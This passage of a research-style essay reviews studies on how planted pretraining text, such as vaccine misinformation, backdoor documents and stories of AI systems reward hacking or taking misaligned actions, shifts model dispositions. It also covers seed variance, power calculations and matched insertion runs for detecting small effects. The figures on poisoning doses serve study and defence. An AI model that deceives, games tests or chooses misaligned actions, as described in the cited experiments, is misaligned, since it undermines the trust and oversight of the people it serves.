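A second result at 0.001% of the corpus comes from an experiment with medical misinformation, this time in the form of articles. Alber, Yang and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine*, and AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises it. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, spread over 2,000 articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

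If 4.8% is a relative increase, it would raise a 20% rate of harmful answers to 21%. If it means percentage points, the effect is about half the shift that Graf and colleagues measured in their largest base model. The articles taught the model false claims about vaccines, so the experiment partly measures what the model learned as fact. The experiment also used about seven times as many documents as the three hundred articles, and about twice as many tokens.

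### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues studied something much closer to the case of the three hundred articles, though with vastly more documents. They generated documents of many kinds, from news articles to film summaries, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The system takes the misaligned action in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other. Each set had about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 test questions. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

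The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. For two of the models, they added synthetic text to both stages at about 1% of the data. This came to 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times the text in the 250 backdoor documents. They also tried adding 500 million tokens late in training, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it.

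The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. "Matched" questions are those with corresponding documents. The figures for the post-trained models come from tests in which the system prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Synthetic text added | Base, matched | Base, unmatched | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, unmatched |
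|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned AI, after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned AI, after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

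Training on 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AI raised the base model's misalignment score from 45% to 51% on matched questions, which had corresponding documents in the training text, but left it at 40% on unmatched ones. A general disposition to misbehave should have raised both scores, so the six-point rise may reflect what the model learned about those particular scenarios. Text about aligned AI had a far larger effect on both sets, cutting the score from 45% to 9% on matched questions and from 40% to 6% on unmatched ones.

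The error bars on all of Tice and colleagues' scores reflect variation across prompt wordings, not across training seeds. They did one training run per condition because repeated pretraining would have cost too much. They cite research suggesting that training dynamics are fairly stable across seeds, but did not check this for their misalignment score. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain a drop of 36 points, but it could plausibly explain much of a six-point rise.

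The models given text about misaligned AI late in training provide stronger evidence that such text can shift conduct. They started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the baseline, so they shared any quirks from its first 500 billion tokens. Adding 500 million tokens of the text during midtraining raised the score by more than 20 points on both sets of questions. The rise was much smaller in the model trained on such text throughout, even though it received eleven times as much.

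Post-training then reversed the result for the model that had trained on text about misaligned AI throughout. It chose the misaligned action on 21% of matched questions, compared with 34% for the baseline. Its rate was lower than the baseline's under all four system prompts, on both sets of questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This explanation is plausible, but all eight comparisons involve the same two models, so one unusual run could have produced the pattern. The two models that received the text late showed no reversal and remained about nine points worse than the baseline on matched questions.

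The same model had already behaved oddly before post-training. Its misalignment score fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of text about misaligned AI had not changed. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would explain the drop.

Other experiments in the same study show how much the content of the documents matters. When the researchers filtered out writing about AI, the base model's score on matched questions dropped from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary text about AI has some influence. The researchers also rewrote public-domain novels to include kind AI companions, but the resulting 880 million tokens of fiction improved the models' behavior far less than documents about the test scenarios did. They acknowledge that their synthetic text may have worked so well mainly because it resembled the test questions.

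### Why these results do not scale down

Tice and colleagues tested only one amount of text at each stage, so their results do not show how the effect changes with dose. If the effect is proportional to dose, three hundred articles would have an effect too small to detect.

Graf and colleagues did vary the dose, and the shift was far from proportional to it. Their largest base model shifted by 19.0 points at 0.1% of tokens. Proportional scaling would predict a shift of 0.19 points at a hundredth of that dose, but the measured shift was 11.2. The effect had nearly levelled off by 0.01%, and raising the dose tenfold to 0.1% added only 0.3 points. If Tice and colleagues' dose was also past the point of levelling off, scaling their result down in proportion would greatly underestimate the effect of a small dose.

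Extrapolating in a straight line from a larger dose can also overestimate the effect of a small one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of existing models on text that stated 52 simple facts in many wordings, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the wrong answer in 5% to 9% of cases. The rate rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least nine in ten were. Over the course of training, however, preferences held steady for a long stretch and then flipped abruptly. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 100,000 tokens. The study tested facts rather than dispositions, but if dispositions change in the same way, a dose too small to reach the flip might have almost no effect.

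Another approach is to assume that a fixed number of documents is enough whatever the corpus size, as Souly and colleagues found for simple triggered backdoors. The results from Graf and colleagues allow a rough check, because some of their models trained on similar amounts of planted text but very different amounts of other text. The 65-million-parameter model at the middle dose and the 709-million-parameter model at the lowest dose each received between 260,000 and 284,000 planted tokens. Their base models shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger one had trained on eleven times as much text overall. With ten times as many planted tokens, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

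That is roughly what a constant-number rule would predict, but the check is weak because larger models may learn more from the same passages, which could hide any dilution by other text. The rule fits less well with another comparison, in which the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens and the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 11.2 with 520,000. Even if the rule held for these preferences, it might fail for deception, because far more of the other text in a corpus is relevant to deception than to whether Citroen is better than Renault.

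Tice and colleagues found that adding text late in training changed the base model much more than including it throughout, even though the late additions used far less text. An estimate of the effect of three hundred articles would therefore have to specify when in training they were added, as well as what they contained.

### What post-training leaves

Some researchers doubt that effects like these matter much in a finished assistant. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to critics who feared that writing about misaligned AI would help bring it about. The group, which publishes scenarios about the future of AI, argues that pretraining is a minority influence on a model's values. It points out that assistants such as Claude behave much more like the helpful characters their developers train them to be than like science fiction robots,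 and that even unwanted habits such as flattery come more often from what post-training rewarded. The group expects post-training's influence to grow as developers spend a larger share of computing power on reinforcement learning. It also calls any single piece of writing "a drop in the ocean", because a model trains on so many other stories about good and bad AI.

The essay's main experimental evidence comes from work by Hu at Anthropic in 2025. One version of a Claude model was trained on invented documents describing Claude as constantly gaming its tests (reward hacking), and another on documents describing it as never doing so. The first was more likely to cheat on a difficult task where cheating was tempting. Post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the difference, while reinforcement learning that taught only the format of answers left some of it. AI Futures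 Project adds that the documents were introduced through fine-tuning, which gives text more influence than it would have in the middle of a pretraining corpus.

The results from Graf and colleagues support this view. At their highest dose, about 40% of the shift survived fine-tuning in the smallest model, compared with 14% in the largest. One of Zhang and colleagues' triggered attacks was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but after safety training, the models showed no measurable increase in unsafe answers. The planted product preferences survived the same post-training, perhaps because it didn't cover printers or cars.

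Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence against the argument. After identical post-training, the model that had trained throughout on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of matched questions, compared with 34% for the baseline. The late documents about misaligned AI also had a lasting effect, which post-training reduced from between 22 and 29 points to about nine. However, the post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples concentrated on misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information. Examples aimed at deception and power-seeking might have left a smaller gap.

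In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how much post-training it takes to override a motivation from midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They trained the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), on 190 million tokens of such documents, then on general instruction following, and finally on 8,192 examples of the dispatching task. In all of these examples, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

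The researchers then gave the models cases where the two motivations led to different choices. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. So the midtraining documents had determined how the models interpreted ambiguous examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the opposite motivation, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. The paper gives two sizes for the conflicting examples, 45,000 and 80,000 tokens, but the midtraining text was more than two thousand times as large by either count.

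Most conditions had a single seed, but a change of 77 points is very large, and the sensitivity to conflicting examples persisted across model sizes and amounts of midtraining. The result shows that a few hundred documents can greatly change a model's conduct. However, these documents were unusually powerful because they demonstrated the exact task in the test, the model trained on them at the end, and none of the other examples contradicted them. Three hundred articles scattered through pretraining would have none of those advantages.

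A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project essay suggested that a model might fall back on characters it learned in pretraining when it meets situations that post-training does not cover. Baines and colleagues found some evidence on this by leaving two of the charter's rules out of the task examples and testing whether models followed them anyway. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53% of the time after training on charter documents, compared with 19% for a control model. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents had some effect on behavior that post-training did not cover, but it was unreliable. In a second experiment, about an invented programming language, models followed undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning continued.

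Baines and colleagues cite earlier work on midtraining that is similarly divided. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that improvements from such documents could last through reinforcement learning, while Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason. Post-training often weakens a shift, but how much remains depends on what the post-training covers. Three hundred articles could have a more lasting effect in an area it doesn't cover well.

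### How the choice of test can hide a shift

After the 164 conflicting examples, the charter model mostly chose profit. But in ordinary conversation, its responses still showed knowledge of the rules, repeated them and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as responses from the model without the conflicting examples. An auditor who only interviewed the two models would have found almost no difference between them.

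The effect also depended on the method of post-training. With a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 points, compared with 34 after training on examples. When it did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The model had retained the information from midtraining, but that information no longer determined its choices.

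Tice and colleagues found a similar difference between two kinds of questionnaire. The synthetic documents changed their models' answers about high-stakes choices by up to 44 points, but the same models differed very little on a test of five broad personality traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness. A tester using only the personality test might have concluded that 5.5 billion tokens of text had almost no effect.

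The scoring method can also hide an effect. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) studied how the style of writing about animal welfare affects a model's views on the subject. They fine-tuned two base models on sets of 100 passages of about 140 characters each, so a whole set contained only about 3,500 tokens. Passages came in pairs that covered the same topic but differed in one feature. For example, one version might say that sensors "conclusively confirmed" an animal was trapped, and the other that preliminary data suggested it.

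The researchers wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that favoured animal welfare and another that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. Before any fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, so a count of preferred answers could hardly have increased. The researchers therefore mainly used the average difference in log-probability per token between the two answers. This measures how strongly a model prefers one answer, so it can change even when the model's choice stays the same.

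The original one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.77 on this scale. Training it on confident passages led to a score 0.19 higher than training it on tentative versions. The effect on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model was only 0.01, too small to distinguish from chance. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 passages may be close to the minimum for shifting a model of that size. Most of the fine-tuned Llama models scored below the original, including many trained on the more persuasive versions. Comparing matched sets showed which features made a difference, whereas comparing the models only with the original would have suggested that most of this writing weakened support for animal welfare.

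The study fine-tuned models by training a small number of added weights, so its results are weak evidence of how strongly 100 passages would act in pretraining. But this method takes little compute, so the researchers could repeat every condition with five seeds and compare the two versions of each set within the same seed. With these comparisons, they detected a difference of 0.07 on the Llama model between passages set in the present and passages set years ago (p < 0.001).

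## Variation between training runs and how many runs a test needs

Repeating pretraining takes far more compute than repeating Brazilek and Dunn's small fine-tuning runs, so a developer testing whether the three hundred articles made a model more deceptive has to work out beforehand how many runs the test needs. That number depends on the size of the effect the developer wants to detect and on how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to the articles.

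### Where the variation comes from

Chance affects a model's score on a deception test in at least six ways.

| Source | What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The random numbers from which training begins | More runs |
| Data order | When the model trains on each document, and alongside which others | More runs |
| Drift between checkpoints | The exact step at which training stops | Averaging several late checkpoints, or more runs |
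| Sampling of answers | The random choice of words as a model writes | More answers, more questions or more runs |
| Choice of questions | The situations that the test happens to include | More questions |
| Prompt wording | The phrasing and format of each question | More wordings |

All the models in an experiment usually answer the same questions in the same wording, so training more models cannot correct for a poor set of questions or a misleading format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. All 12 of the fine-tuned models they compared seemed to have lost about 3 points of accuracy on common-sense questions. When the researchers asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, they found a gain of 1.7 points instead, so the apparent loss came from the original format.

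Changing either the starting weights or the data order is enough to make training runs differ. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same 200 million tokens of web text and averaged their predictions. The average predicted new text better than a single model did, so the models had learned somewhat different things. Varying only the starting weights, or only the data order, gave most of this benefit. Fixing one and varying the other will therefore probably still leave much of the run-to-run variation.

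Scores also drift during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested the final 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model on a set of science exam questions, and the highest and lowest accuracies were 1.7 percentage points apart. Such drift can reverse a conclusion. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, studied whether models learn better if they first train briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets. In one case, the brackets appeared to raise a model's score on a grammar test by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint, but the average effect over the last six checkpoints tested was a loss of 0.3 points. The last-checkpoint and average estimates had opposite signs on the grammar test in 6 of the 12 combinations of model size and training data, but in none of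 them for average accuracy on ten broader benchmarks.

Averaging over late checkpoints requires only some extra testing. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on a combined score for 30 benchmarks. But all the checkpoints of a run share its seed, so averaging over them does not reduce the variation between seeds.

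A developer can still identify an unusually noisy test from a single run by measuring how much its score drifts between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that drifted more between checkpoints also varied more across these runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). However, the correlation doesn't show how far apart two seeds would be on a new test of deception.

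### Why more questions cannot replace more runs

If a model picks the deceptive option on a share p of Q questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(p(1 − p)/Q). Tice and colleagues used 4,174 questions, and their baseline model chose the misaligned action on roughly 45% of those with matching documents. At that rate, 4,174 questions give a standard error of

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 4,174) ≈ 0.0077

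or about 0.8 percentage points. Now let σ be the standard deviation between seeds that would remain if the test had unlimited questions. The standard deviation of one model's measured score is then

√(σ² + p(1 − p)/Q)

If σ is 2 points, this comes to 2.14 points. Ten times as many questions would reduce it to 2.01, and no number of questions would bring it below 2.

Heineman and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested random subsets of several benchmarks. Adding questions helped up to about a thousand, but some benchmarks improved little beyond that. A 300-question subset of one science test had less noise between checkpoints than a full set of about 30,000 machine-written questions.

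Adding questions can even make false positives more common if the analysis ignores run-to-run variation. Suppose the articles have no effect, and a developer trains one model with them and one without, then compares the two using a standard significance test that treats the questions as the only source of chance. With 4,174 questions, any gap above about 2.1 points would count as significant. If σ is 2 points, run-to-run variation alone would produce gaps that large nearly half the time. With ten times as many questions, the threshold would fall to about 0.7 points, and the false positive rate would rise to about four in five. This happens because the extra questions make the estimate of the difference between the two models more precise, even though that difference comes from run-to-run variation rather than the articles.

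### How much scores vary between seeds

Broad measures of ability are often fairly stable across training runs. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with each model trained on about 300 billion tokens. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only 2 of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Kim and colleagues estimated that the lowest loss one of their training recipes could reach with unlimited parameters was 3.43, and this estimate changed by at most 0.02 across three seeds.

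Models trained with different seeds can have similar total scores but answer many questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured agreement between such models using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It settled at about 0.5. If every question had two equally popular options, that kappa would mean two models agree on 75% of questions. Much of the disagreement cancels out when a tester averages over many questions. The total score varies because of shifts that affect many questions in the same direction, such as a general preference for one kind of answer.

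The same models varied widely on tests of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, with too few questions or poorly written ones, and doubt that the models differed so much in bias. One could check by giving the models a second bias test. If the same seeds scored high on both, the differences would be real. A test of dispositions resembles a bias test more than a science exam, so its scores would probably vary widely too, and either source of variation would make a small shift harder to detect.

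Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a much larger spread. They fine-tuned a Qwen model of about 36 billion parameters three times on the same Greek data, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured in single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

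They describe this training variation as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points expected for a test of this size. They seem to be comparing a full range with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds, at 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large. The variance between seeds, which determines how many runs a test needs, is then more than six times the sampling variance.

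Changing the seed can shift a disposition, such as a general habit of answering, even when the data stay the same. Some of the test's logic questions asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In one comparison, a change of seed reduced the share of true statements that a model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had become much more inclined to answer "unknown". Other habits barely changed, such as the typical length of the models' written reasoning, which stayed between 132 and 152 words in the three runs that scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

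In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented documents meant to instil a new behaviour, then checked whether, as a side effect, the model had become worse at telling real people, companies and drugs from made-up ones. They measured the gap between how likely the model rated the real ones to exist and how likely it rated the made-up ones. One method was to train the base model on the documents and add the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. Under three seeds, this gave gaps of 69.3, 72.3 and 77.1 points. Training the finished assistant directly gave 32.1, 28.0 and 33.7. The pooled standard deviation within each method was about 3.5 points, which is small compared with the roughly 40-point difference between methods but would easily hide a half-point shift.

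Neither of these fine-tuning studies shows how much results would vary between full pretraining runs, because all their runs for a given method started from the same trained model. The pretraining studies by van der Wal, Heineman and Kim and their colleagues did not measure deception. A developer testing the three hundred articles therefore can't look up σ and has to estimate it.

### The number of runs

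Suppose a developer trains n models with the articles and n without, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

The developer also wants a good chance of passing that threshold if the articles really do have an effect. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, known as 80% power, the true effect δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

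δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

For example, if σ is 2 points and the effect δ is 0.5 points, such as an increase in deception from 20% to 20.5%, the developer would need about 251 runs in each group. Each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter runs would cost about $40,000, so the total for runs of that size would be about $20 million. For an effect of 6 points, the formula gives two runs per group, but the developer would need about four because they would also have to estimate σ from those few runs.

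Because n is proportional to the square of σ/δ, halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. If effects shrink in proportion to dose, three hundred articles might shift a score by a thousandth of a point, and detecting that would take more than 60 million runs per group. Detecting a shift of 11 points, which Graf and colleagues measured after inserting about as much text, would take only a few. Whether the experiment is feasible therefore depends mostly on which of these shifts is closer to the true effect for deception.

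Repeating runs is cheaper with smaller models. Heineman and colleagues trained their 20 one-billion-parameter models in a total of 23,000 processor-hours. At the same hourly rate, that is about $2,300 per model, so 502 such runs would cost about $1.2 million. But the developer would have to assume that the articles affect a larger model similarly.

A larger difficulty is that a few runs give a very poor estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They aimed for 90% power, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28, and concluded that detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per group. Using the ends of their interval instead of 4.4 gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per group. Ten runs would narrow the interval to roughly 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, but the number of runs needed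 would still vary sevenfold across it.

The formula also assumes that scores spread fairly evenly around their average. Two of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs scored about 76 and the third scored 69, which they suggest may reflect an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. One failed run among ten can dominate its group's average. A developer could exclude such runs if the rule for doing so is fixed beforehand and based on something other than the deception score, such as a spike in training loss. Otherwise the developer could too easily discard runs with unwelcome results.

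### What pairing saves

A developer can reduce the number of runs by giving each model trained with the articles a partner with the same starting weights and data order. Subtracting one score from the other then cancels much of the run-to-run variation. Let ρ be the correlation between partners' scores across seeds. The number of pairs needed is then

n = 2(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

With σ = 2, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, this comes to about 25 pairs, or 50 runs instead of 502. If ρ = 0, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

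Yamaguchi and colleagues paired pretraining runs in this way. For each of three seeds, they trained one three-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens with the initial training on brackets and one without it. The models without it averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across ten benchmarks, a range of 0.5 points. The brackets raised these averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, a range of 0.2. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.9 between paired runs, although three pairs of rounded scores allow only a rough estimate.

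Pairing runs by seed did not help on every measure. The researchers also tested how well the models could repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text, scoring them by how hard the text was for them to predict. Without the brackets, the scores spanned a range of 0.049. The effect of the brackets spanned a range of 0.087, from an improvement of 0.073 to a deterioration of 0.014. Matching the seeds removed none of the variation, and the paired differences were somewhat more scattered than differences between unmatched runs would have been.

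The results from Nutter and colleagues fall in between. Matching their two training methods by seed gives differences of 37.2, 44.3 and 43.4 points, with a standard deviation of 3.9, compared with about 4.9 if the runs had been unrelated. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.4, which would cut the number of runs needed by about 40% rather than 90%. The weaker correlation is unsurprising because their two methods started from different versions of the model.

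The correlation therefore has to be measured on the same behaviour score that the developer plans to use. A correlation measured on general benchmarks could lead the developer to greatly underestimate how many runs a test of deception needs.

### What a null result means

Developers often have a fixed budget, so it can be more useful to turn the formula around and ask what a given number of runs could detect. The minimum detectable effect is

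2.8 × σ√(2/n)

for unpaired runs, and √(1 − ρ) times that for paired ones. The table assumes that σ is 2 points and known in advance, and that each run costs $40,000. With only five or ten runs per group, the true minimum would be somewhat higher, because the developer would have to estimate σ from the same runs.

| Runs per group | Minimum detectable effect, unpaired (points) | Minimum detectable effect, paired with ρ = 0.9 (points) | Cost of both groups |
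|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | $0.4 million |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.8 | $0.8 million |
| 25 | 1.6 | 0.5 | $2 million |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.25 | $8 million |
| 250 | 0.5 | 0.16 | $20 million |

Suppose the developer trains ten unpaired models with the articles and ten without, and finds no significant difference. If the articles raise deception by half a point, this experiment had only about a 9% chance of detecting the effect. A null result was likely whether or not the effect exists, so it provides almost no evidence about an effect of that size. It is evidence against an effect of five points, which the experiment would almost certainly have detected.

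If a report gives only "no significant effect", readers can't tell these cases apart. The range of effects that fit the data is more informative. If the measured difference were 0.2 points, the 95% interval would run from about −1.6 to 2.0. That would give some reassurance to a developer who considers a two-point rise in deception unacceptable, but not to one worried about a half-point rise.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With ten runs per group, a difference must exceed about 1.75 points to be significant. If the true effect is half a point, every significant result will overstate the effect's size at least threefold, and a few will have the wrong sign.

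With only one run per condition, σ can't be estimated from an experiment's own data, and neither can the minimum detectable effect. For example, Tice and colleagues found a six-point rise in misalignment after training on text about misaligned AI, using one run per condition. A difference of that size between two single runs would be about two standard deviations from zero if σ were 2 points, but less than one if σ were 4.4 points, as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuning runs.

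### Testing many traits

The three hundred articles might affect something other than deception, so a developer may be tempted to test for flattery, power-seeking, honesty about mistakes and many other traits as well. At the 5% level, each test has a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

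This figure changes if the traits tend to rise and fall together, but the problem remains. The same problem arises when a developer tries several question sets, checkpoints or scoring rules and reports whichever shows the largest effect.

The easiest remedy is pre-registration, which means choosing one outcome before training begins and recording it publicly, along with the number of runs and the method of analysis. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it to test whether carefully selected training examples worked better than random ones. An earlier comparison of their datasets had seemed to show that smaller, selected sets were better, but those datasets also differed in other ways. For the new test, they predicted an advantage of more than 2 points, and the scores were 69.5 and 69.0. Because they had stated the prediction in advance, they could not easily reinterpret the half-point gap as a success.

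Pre-registration takes no extra computing power, but the developer may register a test that misses the situations in which the articles affect the model's behavior. The developer can still examine other traits, as long as they treat any surprising result as a lead to test on new runs, which do take extra computing power.

Another remedy is to keep all the tests and require stronger evidence from each. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 traits, each result would have to be significant at the 0.25% level, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with about 3.02. Detecting a half-point effect on any one trait would then take about 480 runs per group instead of 251. Less strict methods limit the expected share of false findings among those reported. They need fewer runs, but some of the reported effects are probably not real.

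### Finer measurements

A developer can also replace yes-or-no scores with scores based on probabilities. Probability-based scores can detect shifts too small to change a model's choices, as in Brazilek and Dunn's study.

Heineman and colleagues tested this idea on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They defined a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between the scores of any two models trained with similar computing power, divided by the average score. They defined noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its final checkpoints, also divided by the average. They then replaced the usual scores, such as accuracy, with a measure of how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. The signal-to-noise ratio of a combined score for all 30 benchmarks rose from 10.0 to 31.5. Predictions about which dataset would be better for a larger model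 were correct 83.7% of the time, up from 77.0%.

If the ratio of a disposition shift to run-to-run variation also tripled, a test would need about a ninth as many runs. But that ratio will probably improve less, because the signal in this study came from models trained on entirely different datasets, which differ far more than two models whose training data differs by three hundred articles. The study also measured noise across checkpoints of a single run rather than across seeds. And a model that predicts all text slightly better will give more probability to the correct answer whether or not its dispositions have changed. Comparing the probabilities of paired deceptive and honest answers, as Brazilek and Dunn did, removes some of this effect.

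Measuring a model's internal activity may also help. Nutter and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to judge whether the model treated a statement as true. Their two training methods differed by 9 points on the probe and by 43 points on the model's stated beliefs. But the probe results varied much less when they retrained with new seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points compared with 3.9, so the probe showed the difference more clearly relative to that variation.

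These finer scores measure behaviour less directly. A small rise in the probability of a deceptive answer may never change what the model does, and a probe can detect a change that has no effect on behaviour. Probability scores also need fixed answers to compare, so they don't suit long tasks in which a model writes its own plans and uses tools. A developer could register a probability score as the main outcome and use a smaller set of realistic tasks to check whether any shift also appears in behaviour. The realistic tasks would need their own minimum detectable effect, which would probably be larger.

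## Insertion experiments with matched training runs

Pairing runs by seed saves money only if the two runs stay alike in everything except the documents under test. In an insertion experiment, one run includes the documents and the other omits them. Keeping the runs otherwise alike is difficult because changing a single row of training text slightly alters every later step of training.

### Building the runs

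The partial rerun that Nadkarni and colleagues propose requires a checkpoint's weights, the optimizer state saved with them, the learning-rate schedule, and the exact order of the training text that followed the checkpoint. The optimizer state holds running averages of recent gradients and affects the size of the next updates.

New documents should replace existing text. Adding three hundred documents instead would lengthen the run and push later documents into different batches, so the two runs would differ in more than the inserted documents. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining text to study memorisation. It spliced each item into a gap between two documents, then trimmed the sequence back to its original length.

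The control run needs placebo documents, which match the tested ones in length, style and topic but lack the content under test. They go into the same positions as the tested documents, so both runs lose the same original text. The choice of placebo determines what the experiment measures. For the three hundred articles about deceptive AI systems, the simplest placebo is the same articles with the deception edited out. Using articles about deceptive people would instead test whether it matters that the deceiver is an AI. Articles about honest AI systems would be a poor placebo because Tice and colleagues found that text about well-behaved AI has a strong effect of its own, which the comparison would mix with the effect of the deception articles.

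Nadkarni and colleagues came close to testing a disposition in this way when they swapped pronouns in pretraining text to study gender bias. They edited the text for 500 steps of pretraining a one-billion-parameter model and 150 steps of pretraining a seven-billion-parameter model. Both models were less biased than models retrained on the original text. However, they measured bias at the end of the edited steps, so the result doesn't show whether the change would have lasted.

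The researchers repeated each of these runs three times, because runs with the same starting checkpoint and the same data gave different results. They attribute the differences to how training is divided among processors. In the experiments on facts, they also scored the models on questions the edits did not target. Accuracy on those questions barely changed, which is evidence that the edits had not simply damaged the models.

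### What one changed row does

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, eliminated the hardware noise and tested a very small insertion. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four conditions. The four runs for each seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. One run, the twin, then continued unchanged. In each of the other three, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in that step's batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. The passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly drummed for the Beatles, in one run, an invented account of a session pianist called Gizmo Harrington in another, and a string of random characters in the third.

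The models learned the prose passages from this one exposure. Fifty steps later, the models trained on the invented account predicted it better than the models trained on the true one, by 0.039 nats per token. The models trained on the true account predicted that account better, by 0.044 nats per token. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and an improvement of 0.04 nats per token means the model gives the correct tokens about 4% more probability on average. Both differences appeared with all eight seeds.

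By the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009 nats, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The minimum detectable effects were 0.025 nats for the invented account and 0.079 for the true one. If the early effects had lasted at full size, the experiment would probably have detected the effect of the invented account but could easily have missed that of the true one.

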